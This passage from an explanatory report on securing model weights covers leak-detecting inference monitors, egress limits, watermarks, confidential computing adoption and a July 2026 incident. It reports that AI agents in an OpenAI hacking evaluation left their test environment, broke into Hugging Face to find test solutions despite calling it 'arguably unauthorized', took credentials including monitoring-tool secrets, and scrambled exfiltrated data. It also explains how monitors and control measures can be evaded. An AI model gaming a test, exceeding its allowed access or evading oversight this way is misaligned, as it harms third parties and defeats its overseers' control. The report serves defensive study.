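so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If half the answers contain a mismatch, the evidence typically passes 200 after ten or eleven answers. A theorem from 1939 guarantees that a quantity with no upward tendency, starting at 1, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise the alarm at that point. They allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring *q*, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the monitor's lifetime. In practice they run seven versions with different definitions of a large mismatch and average the results.

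They tested the monitor on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Against an attacker who didn't know the seed, it raised the alarm in every simulated run, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms in the matching honest runs. For comparison, they turned the earlier classification into an alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token. That alarm missed the attack in every run and went off in every honest run. The earlier paper had not proposed such an alarm, but the result shows that classifying single tokens is not enough.

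An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can restrict the changes to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every run, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token in every run of 250 answers. Honest answers from that model contain more large mismatches, which makes the leak harder to detect.

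A leak that small is nearly useless for stealing a large model. Brown and colleagues assume that a tenth of the output can carry hidden data, or about 3.6 bits per token. At that rate, the 200,000 accounts would receive the 57 GB version of the Qwen model in 95 days, compared with about 31 years at 0.030 bits per token. But a 32-byte data key would fit in roughly 8,400 tokens, or about 30 answers of the length in the experiment, so verification protects the weights much better than it protects the key.

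The company can make it harder to hide data by keeping the seed on a separate machine, so that the inference server never has access to it. It can also stop returning token probabilities to customers. The attackers in these tests needed those probabilities to decode the hidden data, although an attacker could design a slower method that works without them.

The 1% guarantee holds only while the service behaves as it did when the company measured *q*. A software update, a change in what customers ask, or a server that was already compromised during the measurement can invalidate it. The tests also processed one request at a time. Real servers process many together, which is the most common cause of rounding differences, so an attacker may be able to hide more data in real traffic than in these experiments.

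### Covering every exit

Caps and verification work only if the company is watching every connection through which the weights could leave. Inference servers also have connections for logs, backups and administrators, and any of these could carry the weights if the cap doesn't cover them. Training clusters and partners' data centres hold copies too, and each needs its own limits. The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic of all the servers, because an attacker who controlled 10,000 of them would need to send only about 40 MB of the Qwen file from each, which a limit on individual machines could easily miss.

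Physical theft avoids the network, so Greenblatt's design for a data centre has thick walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves. Several independent devices, ideally made by different manufacturers, count the data on the outgoing cable. An attacker could still send information through the timing of messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explicitly excludes this channel from its bound on leakage.

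For verification to work, the attacker must not be able to change the logs, predict which answers the company will check, or take over the verification server. That server runs a trusted copy of the model, so it is another place where someone could steal the weights. But it doesn't need to be fast or reachable from the internet, so the company can isolate it much more strictly than an inference server.

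A developer whose model runs in a customer's data centre can't easily meet these conditions. If the customer is a bank that controls both the network and the server room, the developer needs the bank's cooperation to cap the traffic or check the answers.

### Identifying a stolen copy

If a theft succeeds, a forensic watermark can help the owner trace the stolen copy. The watermark is a hidden pattern of tiny changes to the weights that has almost no effect on the model's answers. Brown and colleagues encoded a 128-bit label stating when and where the copy was made, added bits for correcting errors, and spread the result over randomly chosen weights in one layer. Adding the label took a tenth of a second on one GPU once the weights were in memory. A company could therefore label each server's copy differently and later work out which server the weights were stolen from.

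Brown and colleagues could still read the label without error after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens. They did not test the label against deliberate attempts to remove it. Their own compression method would be a severe test, even if a thief used it only to shrink the model, because it replaces all the weights with approximations and then trains the model on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in their test.

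The owner also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the label. This is easy if the thief publishes them, but the owner has nothing to examine if the thief keeps the model private or offers only its answers. Labels also complicate integrity checks, because each labelled copy has a different hash. The owner has to either sign every copy separately or add the label after the server has verified the file.

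## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was detected

In July 2026, AI agents, which are language models that work through tools such as a command line, broke into the production systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. Some agents left their test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and searched for them there. They got in through a malicious dataset that one of Hugging Face's processing workers opened. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. Both models ran with reduced safeguards.

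*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Hugging Face's summary of its technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test*, a security vendor's reading of the timeline, 4,914 of these took place before the agents reached Hugging Face, so the company could not have detected them at the time. The reconstruction also depended on some luck. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from an outside machine they had used as a base, and matched these with its own. A company without the attacker's logs would probably have reconstructed much less.

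Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI reports stolen model weights. The only customer content that the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also took production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Some vendors have presented the case as a theft of models, which the two companies' accounts don't support. For example, Security Arsenal's *OpenAI's Post-Incident AI Security Controls* (2026) treats it as an exposure of model artefacts and gives advice on model exfiltration.

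### The weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face gets alerts from several sources, including live monitoring of running programs and a central search over its logs. A language model reads these alerts to separate real attacks from daily noise, a step called triage. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits this system with flagging the compromise by connecting several signals that were each ambiguous on their own.

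Triage involves recognising which alerts belong together and deciding how urgent they are. In Anzenna's account, the system connected the alerts correctly but rated the result too low to page the engineer on call. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* instead attributes the problem to a failure to connect the alerts, based on the same timeline. Anzenna's account fits the other evidence better, including Hugging Face's own statement and Evron's notes in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*. Evron hosted a briefing by the responders and recorded that their systems raised alerts at the wrong level of criticality.

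The table combines times from OpenAI's report and from noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event at Hugging Face | Hours since the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A worker returns its own secrets to the agents | 0 |
| Saturday, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a worker | 11.5 |
| Saturday, by 19:53 | They have full control of a server | 15 |
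| Saturday, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives them administrator access to several clusters | 18 |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code | 44 |
| Monday, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access | 58 |

As Anzenna notes, Hugging Face does not say when the alert fired. Outsiders therefore know only that the response came within about 58 hours of the first leak.

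Most of that time fell on a weekend, so one of Hugging Face's remedies was to have high-severity signals page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. If the first command had triggered a page, responders would have had about six and a half hours before the agents gained administrator access to several clusters, and nearly 33 hours before they downloaded the source code. But faster paging only helps if the system rates the alert's severity correctly.

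That is difficult on a site like Hugging Face. In a post for the training organisation SANS, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) writes that the agents' early exploration appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. Evron adds that customers' legitimate agents behave much like attackers. Lowering the threshold would bring back the false alarms that triage is meant to remove. The system could instead raise the severity as weak signals accumulate on the same worker or account.

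Language models may also be too slow to read every alert during a fast attack. Some people at Evron's briefing suggested using smaller classifiers for triage.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The table follows its technical report.

| Date | Signal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not become clear to the leaders of incident response |
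| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open services on other machines | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal server that supplies software packages | Responders found an administrator-level compromise and took the server offline; OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts connected with that server | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

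OpenAI's problem was interpretation more than missing telemetry. On 27 June, the responders correctly identified the test and the message board. They may have found the port sweep less alarming because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. People can overlook a real attack when the activity has a known and apparently harmless explanation, especially if nobody checks whether it has stayed within the test.

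OpenAI lists no alert during the attack on Hugging Face. The 19 July alert came nearly six days after that attack ended and concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Less than three hours after the alert, while the runs were still active, agents read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect the intrusion.

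OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so. By then, Hugging Face had detected the attack, cut off access and disclosed the incident publicly without knowing whose agents were responsible.

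### Reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, but it was not running them on these tests. These monitors use a model to check the actions and written reasoning of another model for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security. The agents were often explicit about what they were doing. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but still considered the goal of finding the solution.

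OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the monitors would detect future attacks, because OpenAI used hindsight during its investigation to make them better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. A fairer test would use an attack that the monitors' designers had not studied. Redwood Research independently examined the agents' behaviour, but its review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies.

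OpenAI now requires these monitors for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was the opposite, and the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

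If the two half-hour limits had applied to the 19 July alert, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the rule was written for chain-of-thought alerts, and this one came from an ordinary security tool, so OpenAI needs equally firm rules for both kinds of alert.

OpenAI is also extending its ordinary monitoring. It is collecting identity, network and administrative logs consistently across its research systems, putting more sensors on individual machines, and checking approved network connections for exfiltration and unusual volumes of data. Decoys and automatic attack tests are meant to reveal gaps. A new tool should let responders stop every evaluation of a given type at once. It would have been useful on 19 July, when responders had to start disabling ExploitGym across the research environment while agents were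 still active.

### Analysing the attack with a language model

After the attack, Hugging Face used language-model agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents built a timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. The detailed public timeline appeared on 27 July, two weeks after the last action in the attack.

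The log analysis nearly failed because Hugging Face first used commercial models, whose providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. According to noze, the models included Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to test such a model before an incident and have it ready to run.

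The agents had also split, compressed and scrambled much of their data. An ordinary text search of the logs found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out how to reverse the scrambling. A company that searches outgoing traffic for passwords or recognisable pieces of a model would have the same difficulty, which is a reason to limit the volume of traffic as well.

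The agents left behind test code that resembled rootkits, which are malware that hides deep inside an operating system. According to the SANS post, Hugging Face couldn't tell the test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images. Rebuilding can take less work than proving that every suspicious file is harmless, but only if the company has clean images and can replace its credentials quickly.

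Outsiders can check part of the account of the intrusion. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. These files show what the agents stored there, but not when Hugging Face's alarms went off.

### Elastic's rules for AI workers

Elastic matched the published stages of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers can already turn on. The table gives the main groups.

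| What the agents did | What Elastic's rules look for |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on a data-processing worker | A worker or web server that starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder |
| Collected passwords and keys | Programs that search environment variables or cloud credential files for secrets |
| Used the stolen credentials in the cluster | Unusual requests for account tokens, and rapid reads of many stored secrets |
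| Took control of a server | New pods with special privileges or access to the host's disk |
| Exchanged commands and data through public websites | Connections to file-sharing services and unfamiliar domains, especially after a program encodes data |

Elastic advises companies to monitor the outcomes of an approved tool's actions rather than trust everything it does. If a company exempts AI coding assistants from its rules because they constantly start programs and install packages, an intruder who takes over an assistant also gets the exemption. At Hugging Face, the agents' commands ran under an approved worker. Elastic would reduce alerts for routine steps, such as repeated package installations, but keep alerts for stolen credentials and unusual destinations even when an approved program is responsible.

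Some of these rules would have triggered late. For the first eleven and a half hours, the agents got secrets by making the worker read its own files and return the contents. They hadn't yet run a command, so a rule that flags a worker starting a shell would not have triggered during that time.

Rules on unusual destinations would have missed part of the traffic too. OpenAI reports that a script on the compromised workers fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face, and a Hugging Face server contacting Hugging Face does not look suspicious. The timing of the requests is more revealing, because at that rate one worker makes 17,280 requests a day. The agents also used request-capture services and text-sharing sites, and Elastic's rules would have been better suited to detecting that traffic.

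Several of Elastic's newer rules look for suspicious programs started by an AI tool. These would have helped little at Hugging Face, because the models ran at OpenAI and only their commands reached Hugging Face's workers. The rules are more relevant to a company whose own agents might misbehave or be taken over by an attacker.

Elastic replayed the intrusion through its Attack Discovery feature, which uses language models to combine scattered alerts into one account of an attack. The replay used public reports and mock data, so it shows how the feature would present the attack but doesn't measure its detection rate or false-alarm rate. Elastic acknowledges that its mapping doesn't cover every method the agents tried. A better test would run the same attack steps on a busy data-processing cluster and count the missed steps and the alarms from normal work.

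### Which signals were specific to AI

Most of the useful signals would have appeared in any cluster under attack. Anzenna lists the use of a server's credentials from an outside address, token requests for accounts the caller doesn't own, and the creation of a privileged pod. The port sweep and the unusual identity requests at OpenAI were equally ordinary signals. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attack itself as ordinary too, except for its speed and autonomy.

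The agents' written reasoning was evidence specific to AI, and only OpenAI could monitor it during the attack. Hugging Face could see other traces of automation. The agents repeated commands that had already worked, followed expert attacks with malformed commands, and left the names of tests in their searches. Elastic recommends using such signs as context because they are too weak to justify an alarm on their own. They are also weak evidence that an agent is hostile, since a customer's poorly written agent can make the same mistakes.

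The number of attempts made detection harder. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's conclusion that most actions achieved nothing, but their noise hid the path that succeeded. The same persistence could make decoys more effective, which is why the SANS post recommends fake credentials and servers. On 10 July, for example, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, checked that they worked and shared them with the other agents. A decoy among them could have raised an alarm the day before the agents entered production. Decoys are therefore worth testing against AI agents, though this incident did not test them.

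### Whether encrypted weights would have helped

Encrypting model weights would not have changed the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were looking for test solutions. Encryption by the storage service would not have protected those solutions from an agent with a valid credential. The owners could have encrypted the datasets before uploading them and kept the keys elsewhere, but then Hugging Face's workers could not have processed the contents.

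If the agents had tried to take model weights, where the keys were kept would have mattered more than the encryption. At OpenAI, they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read hundreds of secrets. One of those secrets might have let them use a model's wrapping key, though this would have been harder if a key broker had required attestation.

OpenAI tightened its protection of the research model's weights after the incident. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys.

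## How far enterprises have adopted these tools

OpenAI's account of moving its checkpoints and changing their keys is unusual, because few companies describe how they protect their own model weights. Most public information comes from companies that sell protection, and they often announce a product long before anyone relies on it. The evidence for a tool can reach five stages:

1. Announced: the seller has described the tool, but customers can't use it yet.
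2. Preview: some customers can try it, usually without the seller's normal guarantees.
3. Generally available: any customer can buy it, with ordinary support.
4. In production: a named organisation uses it for real work.
5. Tested by outsiders: people who don't sell the tool have measured or attacked it and published what they found.

A tool doesn't always pass through the stages in order. For example, researchers broke parts of confidential computing while many buyers were still trying it out.

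| Tool | Availability | Named users | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage encryption | Generally available, and the default at large cloud providers | OpenAI, for research checkpoints | Decades of public analysis of AES; little on how companies manage their keys |
| GPU confidential computing | Generally available on NVIDIA GPUs; some versions in preview | Apple and Cohere, mainly for users' data | Speed tests by Mozilla's Anonym; successful attacks on the CPU side |
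| Attested key release | On sale from several companies | Deepgram and SpaceXAI, according to NVIDIA | The TEE.fail researchers forged the reports it depends on |
| AI-specific detection rules | Elastic's are ready to use; Splunk's Ollama rule is experimental | No customer with published results | No published detection rates |
| Interface monitoring | On sale, though large model providers build their own | Anthropic and Google | Only the providers' own figures |
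| Inference verification | Research prototype | None | Only its designers' experiments |

Storage encryption is much more widely adopted than the other tools. Nearly every company that keeps a model in a large cloud uses it, including companies that have never considered it. None of the surveys described below measures how many companies also encrypt their weights before uploading them.

### Which chips support confidential computing

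A company can run a model in confidential mode only if its accelerator supports that mode. In early 2026, only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to have their own trusted execution environment, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1's comparison based on public documents. NVIDIA had started researching the feature about six years earlier because one customer asked for it. The feature was on the H100 from July 2023 and became generally available in 2024.

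| Accelerator | Own trusted execution environment | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | Yes | The GPU blocks the host from its memory and signs a report on its own state |
| AMD Instinct | No | The GPU can join a confidential virtual machine over an encrypted link, so its security depends on the CPU |
| Google TPU | No | The newest version checks its firmware at startup; confidential virtual machines protect only the CPU side |
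| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | No | Amazon's Nitro system isolates the server and can verify its software before it decrypts the weights |

The last three rows describe early 2026 and may be out of date. A Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that the company's seventh-generation TPU did not support confidential computing, although two blog posts had suggested it did. The representative said more demand might lead Google to add the feature to its plans.

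The comparison rules out Google's and Amazon's chips because they don't encrypt their memory, but elsiejang1 acknowledges that the H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory either. NVIDIA's advantage is instead that its GPU can reject the host's requests and prove to the model's owner that it is doing so.

The gap matters because the largest developers use several kinds of chip. Anthropic trains and runs models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's chips, and OpenAI has agreed to add hardware from AMD and Broadcom. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so if a developer runs 900 servers in confidential mode and 100 without it, the thief will target the other 100. The developer can keep its most valuable model on the protected chips, but then it can't use its other hardware for that model when demand rises.

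NVIDIA has also extended confidential mode to more settings. Until recently, its designs ran the model in a confidential virtual machine or container. On 21 October 2026 it launched Confidential Bare Metal for developers that rent entire servers and run all their own software on them. Jiemian News (2026) reports in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务* that CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing, and that Google Cloud is extending its support to machines with GB300 GPUs. Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will sell servers certified for NVIDIA's confidential computing. Cohere plans to use the bare-metal version in Model Vault, its service for running models on dedicated servers.

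Google also offers smaller confidential machines with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that these were in preview and should make protected inference affordable for companies that don't need an H100.

A cloud provider's support for a feature is weak evidence of how many customers turn it on. NVIDIA reports that racks of its newest Rubin GPUs are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, but it doesn't say how many of them run in confidential mode. In the third quarter of 2026, ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Expands from CPUs to GPUs, Containers, and Agentic AI* judged confidential computing on CPUs closest to the mass market and described strong momentum for GPUs. ABI sells the full report to the industry it covers and gives no count of users in its summary.

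### Which products protect the model's owner

Sellers use the phrase "confidential AI" for products with different purposes. A hospital that sends patients' records to a rented model wants to hide the records from the model's provider. A developer that installs its model at the hospital wants to hide the weights from the hospital. Both can use the same chips, but they differ in who checks the attestation report and which secret is released afterwards.

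| Product | Main secret | Hidden from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Model Vault, encrypted version | The customer's prompts and answers | Cohere and the cloud provider | Available since 16 September 2026 |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Users' requests | Apple and Google | Preview from summer 2026 |
| Corvex Secure Model Weights | The developer's weights | The cloud operator | Launched on 12 March 2026 |
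| Fortanix Confidential AI | The developer's weights, along with the customer's data | The customer's administrators | On sale |

Cohere charges nothing extra for the encrypted version of Model Vault. Its director of serving inference told Kerner (2026) that every inference returns an attestation report. But in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner found it unclear whether the system verifies the machine for each request or only when it starts.

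Cohere's *Security Model* excludes attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware. An observer can still see the timing and size of requests and which model the customer is using, and the cloud provider can shut the service down. Cohere's weights are inside the same protected machine, so the cloud provider shouldn't be able to read them either, though this benefits Cohere and isn't what customers are buying.

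Corvex, a company that rents out GPUs, aims its product at developers who don't want their cloud provider to see their weights. Data Center Frontier's *Corvex Tests a Faster Path to Liquid-Cooled AI Infrastructure* reports that Corvex has confidential computing running on servers with B200 GPUs and releases the decryption key only after the CPU and GPUs pass attestation. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* says the key exchange uses a method that should resist future quantum computers. This would help against someone who records the exchange today to decrypt it years later.

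BriefGlance reports that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, whereas Data Center Frontier reports that Corvex decrypts them inside protected GPU memory. The second account is consistent with what NVIDIA has published about the B200. Neither publication names a customer that uses the product for its own model.

Fortanix sells to developers who want to install models in customers' data centres. Its software encrypts the weights, code and settings, and packs them into an image for a confidential virtual machine. Fortanix describes the key as non-exportable but also promises to release keys to the verified machine. These claims are compatible if a wrapping key stays in the hardware key store and the machine receives only the data key. If a later check finds any deviation, the system withdraws the key and stops the model. Fortanix (2026) says these cryptographic guarantees replace contractual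 ones, though the developer still needs a contract to guard against physical attacks.

### Named users

Apple is the largest named user of confidential GPUs for AI. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, and until 2026 it ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some new features would run in Google's data centres on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs. NVIDIA wrote at the time that its GPUs "are now used" in the service. InfoQ called the rollout a preview that would grow over the summer, and Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the same period. The service was therefore somewhere between the preview and production stages.

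Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, so it can reject a key stolen from a server bought elsewhere, as in the TEE.fail attack. For components that could leak users' data, Apple also requires evidence traceable to at least two independent manufacturers, so a forged report from one isn't enough. A separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input holds the attested keys.

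These measures protect users' data, but a developer could use them to protect its model weights. They also show how much engineering a company may have to add to what the chip makers provide. Unlike an ordinary buyer, Apple has large security teams and can persuade Google to build with it.

Outsiders have tested Private Cloud Compute more than most products in this field. Apple publishes the software for inspection and pays for reports of flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a researcher's $150,000 reward for a path-traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Confidential hardware doesn't prevent such bugs. Apple has also paid for an independent audit of its controls over how it sets up the service. An auditor checks whether the company followed its own controls over a period, which is useful but a much less demanding test than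 an attack.

The named users who protect weights are smaller, and there is less evidence about them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists two among its success stories. Deepgram, which makes speech models, uses Fortanix and NVIDIA's hardware to protect its weights in customers' data centres, and Dell and SpaceXAI do the same for models on Dell's servers. NVIDIA doesn't name any end customers, such as hospitals or banks, or say how many servers are involved. Fortanix's site quotes an engineer at ElevenLabs, another speech company, as saying that the product lets ElevenLabs offer its models on customers' own servers. That offer may not have led to any installations.

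Google has a similar offer for a much more capable model. daily.dev, which summarises technical news, reports that customers can run Gemini on Blackwell GPUs on their own premises, and it mentions confidential computing for regulated industries in the same announcement. If so, a leading developer is willing to put valuable weights in buildings it doesn't control.

### What security companies sell for detection

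Large security companies have mostly bought their AI products by taking over start-ups.

| Buyer | Start-up | Deal announced | What the start-up's technology does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | Tests models for weaknesses and filters what goes in and out |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | Scans model files for hidden code and tests AI applications |
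| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | Monitors employees' use of AI tools |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | Inspects prompts, answers and the actions of agents |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | Blocks malicious instructions hidden in prompts |

Cisco turned its purchase into AI Defense, and Palo Alto Networks added Protect AI's tools to Prisma AIRS. The cloud providers have extended their own services instead. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud lists the AI services a company runs and raises alerts about suspicious prompts. Amazon's GuardDuty analyses account, network and container activity, including unusual use of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Google's Security Command Center keeps an inventory of a company's models and data, and Google's Model Armor filters prompts and answers.

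Most of the new products monitor prompts, answers and agents, which suits a company worried about a chatbot revealing customers' records. But a thief can copy a weights file from a storage bucket without sending a prompt. The same sellers' older tools for cloud accounts and servers are more likely to detect that theft, provided the customer turns on storage logs and writes rules for the bucket. A buyer who asks only whether a product "secures AI" could end up with a good prompt filter that doesn't detect theft of the weights.

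No independent test appears to have measured how often any of these products detect the theft of a model, or how many false alarms they raise on a busy AI cluster. The best-known public tests of detection products are MITRE's evaluations, which imitate real attacker groups on a test network. The 2025 round included a cloud attack for the first time but was not about AI systems, and Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne did not take part.

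Results from an ordinary network may not carry over to an AI data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that monitoring techniques that work in a company's normal systems may be infeasible at the volume of data AI needs. Responders also hesitate to shut down an AI cluster because every hour of lost computing is expensive.

A buyer can run its own test by copying a harmless dummy model out of its systems in different ways and counting the alarms. Small tests leave a lot of doubt, however. If a product misses a share *m* of all thefts, the chance that it catches 20 in a row is

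(1 − *m*)²⁰.

A product that misses about 14% of thefts (*m* = 0.14) still has a 5% chance of a perfect score in 20 trials, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a miss rate that high. The buyer also has to run the product during several weeks of ordinary work to count its false alarms.

### How many companies use confidential computing

The most detailed survey of confidential computing is in *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025), a report by the research company IDC. In July 2025, IDC asked 600 managers which option best described their organisation's stage of adoption.

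| Answer | Share | Approximate number of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| In production | 18.3% | 110 |
| Piloting or testing | 56.7% | 340 |
| Planning to deploy within 24 months | 18.7% | 112 |
| No active plans | 6.3% | 38 |

The 18% of organisations with the technology in production is a better estimate of use than the 75% that Bues describes as "already using" it. Bues adds the first two rows together, but three quarters of those organisations were only trying the technology. Even 18% is probably too high for companies in general, because IDC surveyed only people who specify or develop systems for confidential or regulated data every week. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include companies that make and sell the technology, sponsored the survey.

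Some respondents may not have fully understood the question. Only 73% said they were familiar or very familiar with confidential computing, so at least 2% of the sample reported using or testing it without knowing it well.

The question also covered every form of confidential computing. An insurer that analyses claims on a protected CPU would count as a production user even if it had never run an AI model there. The survey therefore doesn't measure what share of companies protect model weights on a GPU, which could be far below 18%.

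The results by industry are less certain still. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025) puts production use at 37% in finance, 29% in healthcare and 21% in government. The survey covered 15 industries, so each had about 40 respondents if IDC divided them evenly. At that size, the 37% figure has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points. Finance may well be ahead, since banks have strict rules and valuable data, but the exact size of its lead is unknown.

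Plans to deploy these tools are a poor guide to their actual use, partly because a company with a plan may have no budget for it. *62% Cite Data Sovereignty Risks Slowing AI Cloud Projects*, a summary of a survey connected with the encryption company Arqit, reports that 80% of respondents planned to deploy confidential computing within 12 months, but it gives no sample size. The respondents were network operators and enterprises answering questions about security projects that use AI, so the figure can't be compared with IDC's.

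### What holds companies back

IDC also asked about obstacles, and respondents could choose several.

| Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Checking the chain of trust in attestation | 84.5% |
| A niche technology with little proof that it works | 77.7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 74.7% |
| Cloud providers' inconsistent approaches, which lock customers in | 68.2% |
| Lack of standards | 62.2% |
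| Slower computing | 21.3% |
| Managing keys over their lifetime | 16.3% |

Only about a fifth of respondents named speed as a problem, and far more worried about attestation, although sellers put a lot of effort into showing that confidential mode is fast. Unmitigated Risk's critical assessment, *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, explains why attestation is a concern. A verifier needs a correct reference value for every combination of firmware, startup software, kernel and settings on the company's machines. Five firmware versions, four kernels and three sets of settings could require 60 values, and every update adds more. The post argues that the infrastructure for tracking these values largely doesn't exist.

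The same post counts more than 50 published attacks on trusted execution environments since 2017, but does not conclude that the technology is broken.

Few respondents mentioned keys, perhaps because most were still running pilots. A pilot with one test model needs one key and can tolerate a failed restart. Production systems need key rotation and urgent firmware updates, and customers notice when a server can't get its key.

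Official guidance is starting to fill the gap in standards. NIST published its earlier guidance on confidential computing before the first confidential GPUs shipped. It has since released two open drafts: *Hardware-Enabled Security* (May 2026), which covers confidential computing in the cloud, and *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026), which examines AI data centres for security gaps. Neither draft requires companies to do anything.

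### What companies spend on

Surveys of spending measure the protection of weights even less directly. Their questions use "AI security" to mean at least two things: protecting models and the systems around them (security for AI), and using models to sort alerts or find intruders (AI for security). Buying an assistant for security analysts falls under the second meaning and does not protect a company's own model.

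| Survey | Sample | Sponsor or publisher | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thales, 2025 | Not given here | Thales, which sells encryption and key management | 73% invest in AI-specific security tools | Any investment, including money moved from elsewhere |
| Thales, 2026 | 3,120 respondents in 20 countries | Thales | 30% have a dedicated budget for AI security, up from 20% | Budgets, not tools in use |
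| BCG and GLG, March 2026 | 302 security chiefs | BCG, a consultancy, and GLG, an expert network | Spending expected to rise for one to two years | Expected effect of AI on all security spending |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had suffered a breach | IBM, which sells security services | 13% reported a breach of AI models or applications | Reported incidents |

The two Thales surveys show how much a question's wording affects the result. According to MSP Channel's *AI's fast-moving ecosystem is top GenAI-related security risk*, 73% of respondents in 2025 were investing in AI-specific security tools, using new or existing money, but only 20% had a dedicated budget. Thales (2026) found that 30% had one, while 53% paid for AI security out of their existing security budgets. Help Net Security's *AI risk moves into the security budget spotlight* notes that this keeps AI protection closely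 tied to companies' wider security programmes. The answers don't show that any of the money protects model weights, and it may go to filters for employees' chatbots or to training courses.

In 2025, over two thirds of enterprises that prioritized AI security had bought tools from their cloud provider, and nearly half had bought them from start-ups. So for most buyers, the tools a cloud provider includes in its service probably matter more than those a specialist sells.

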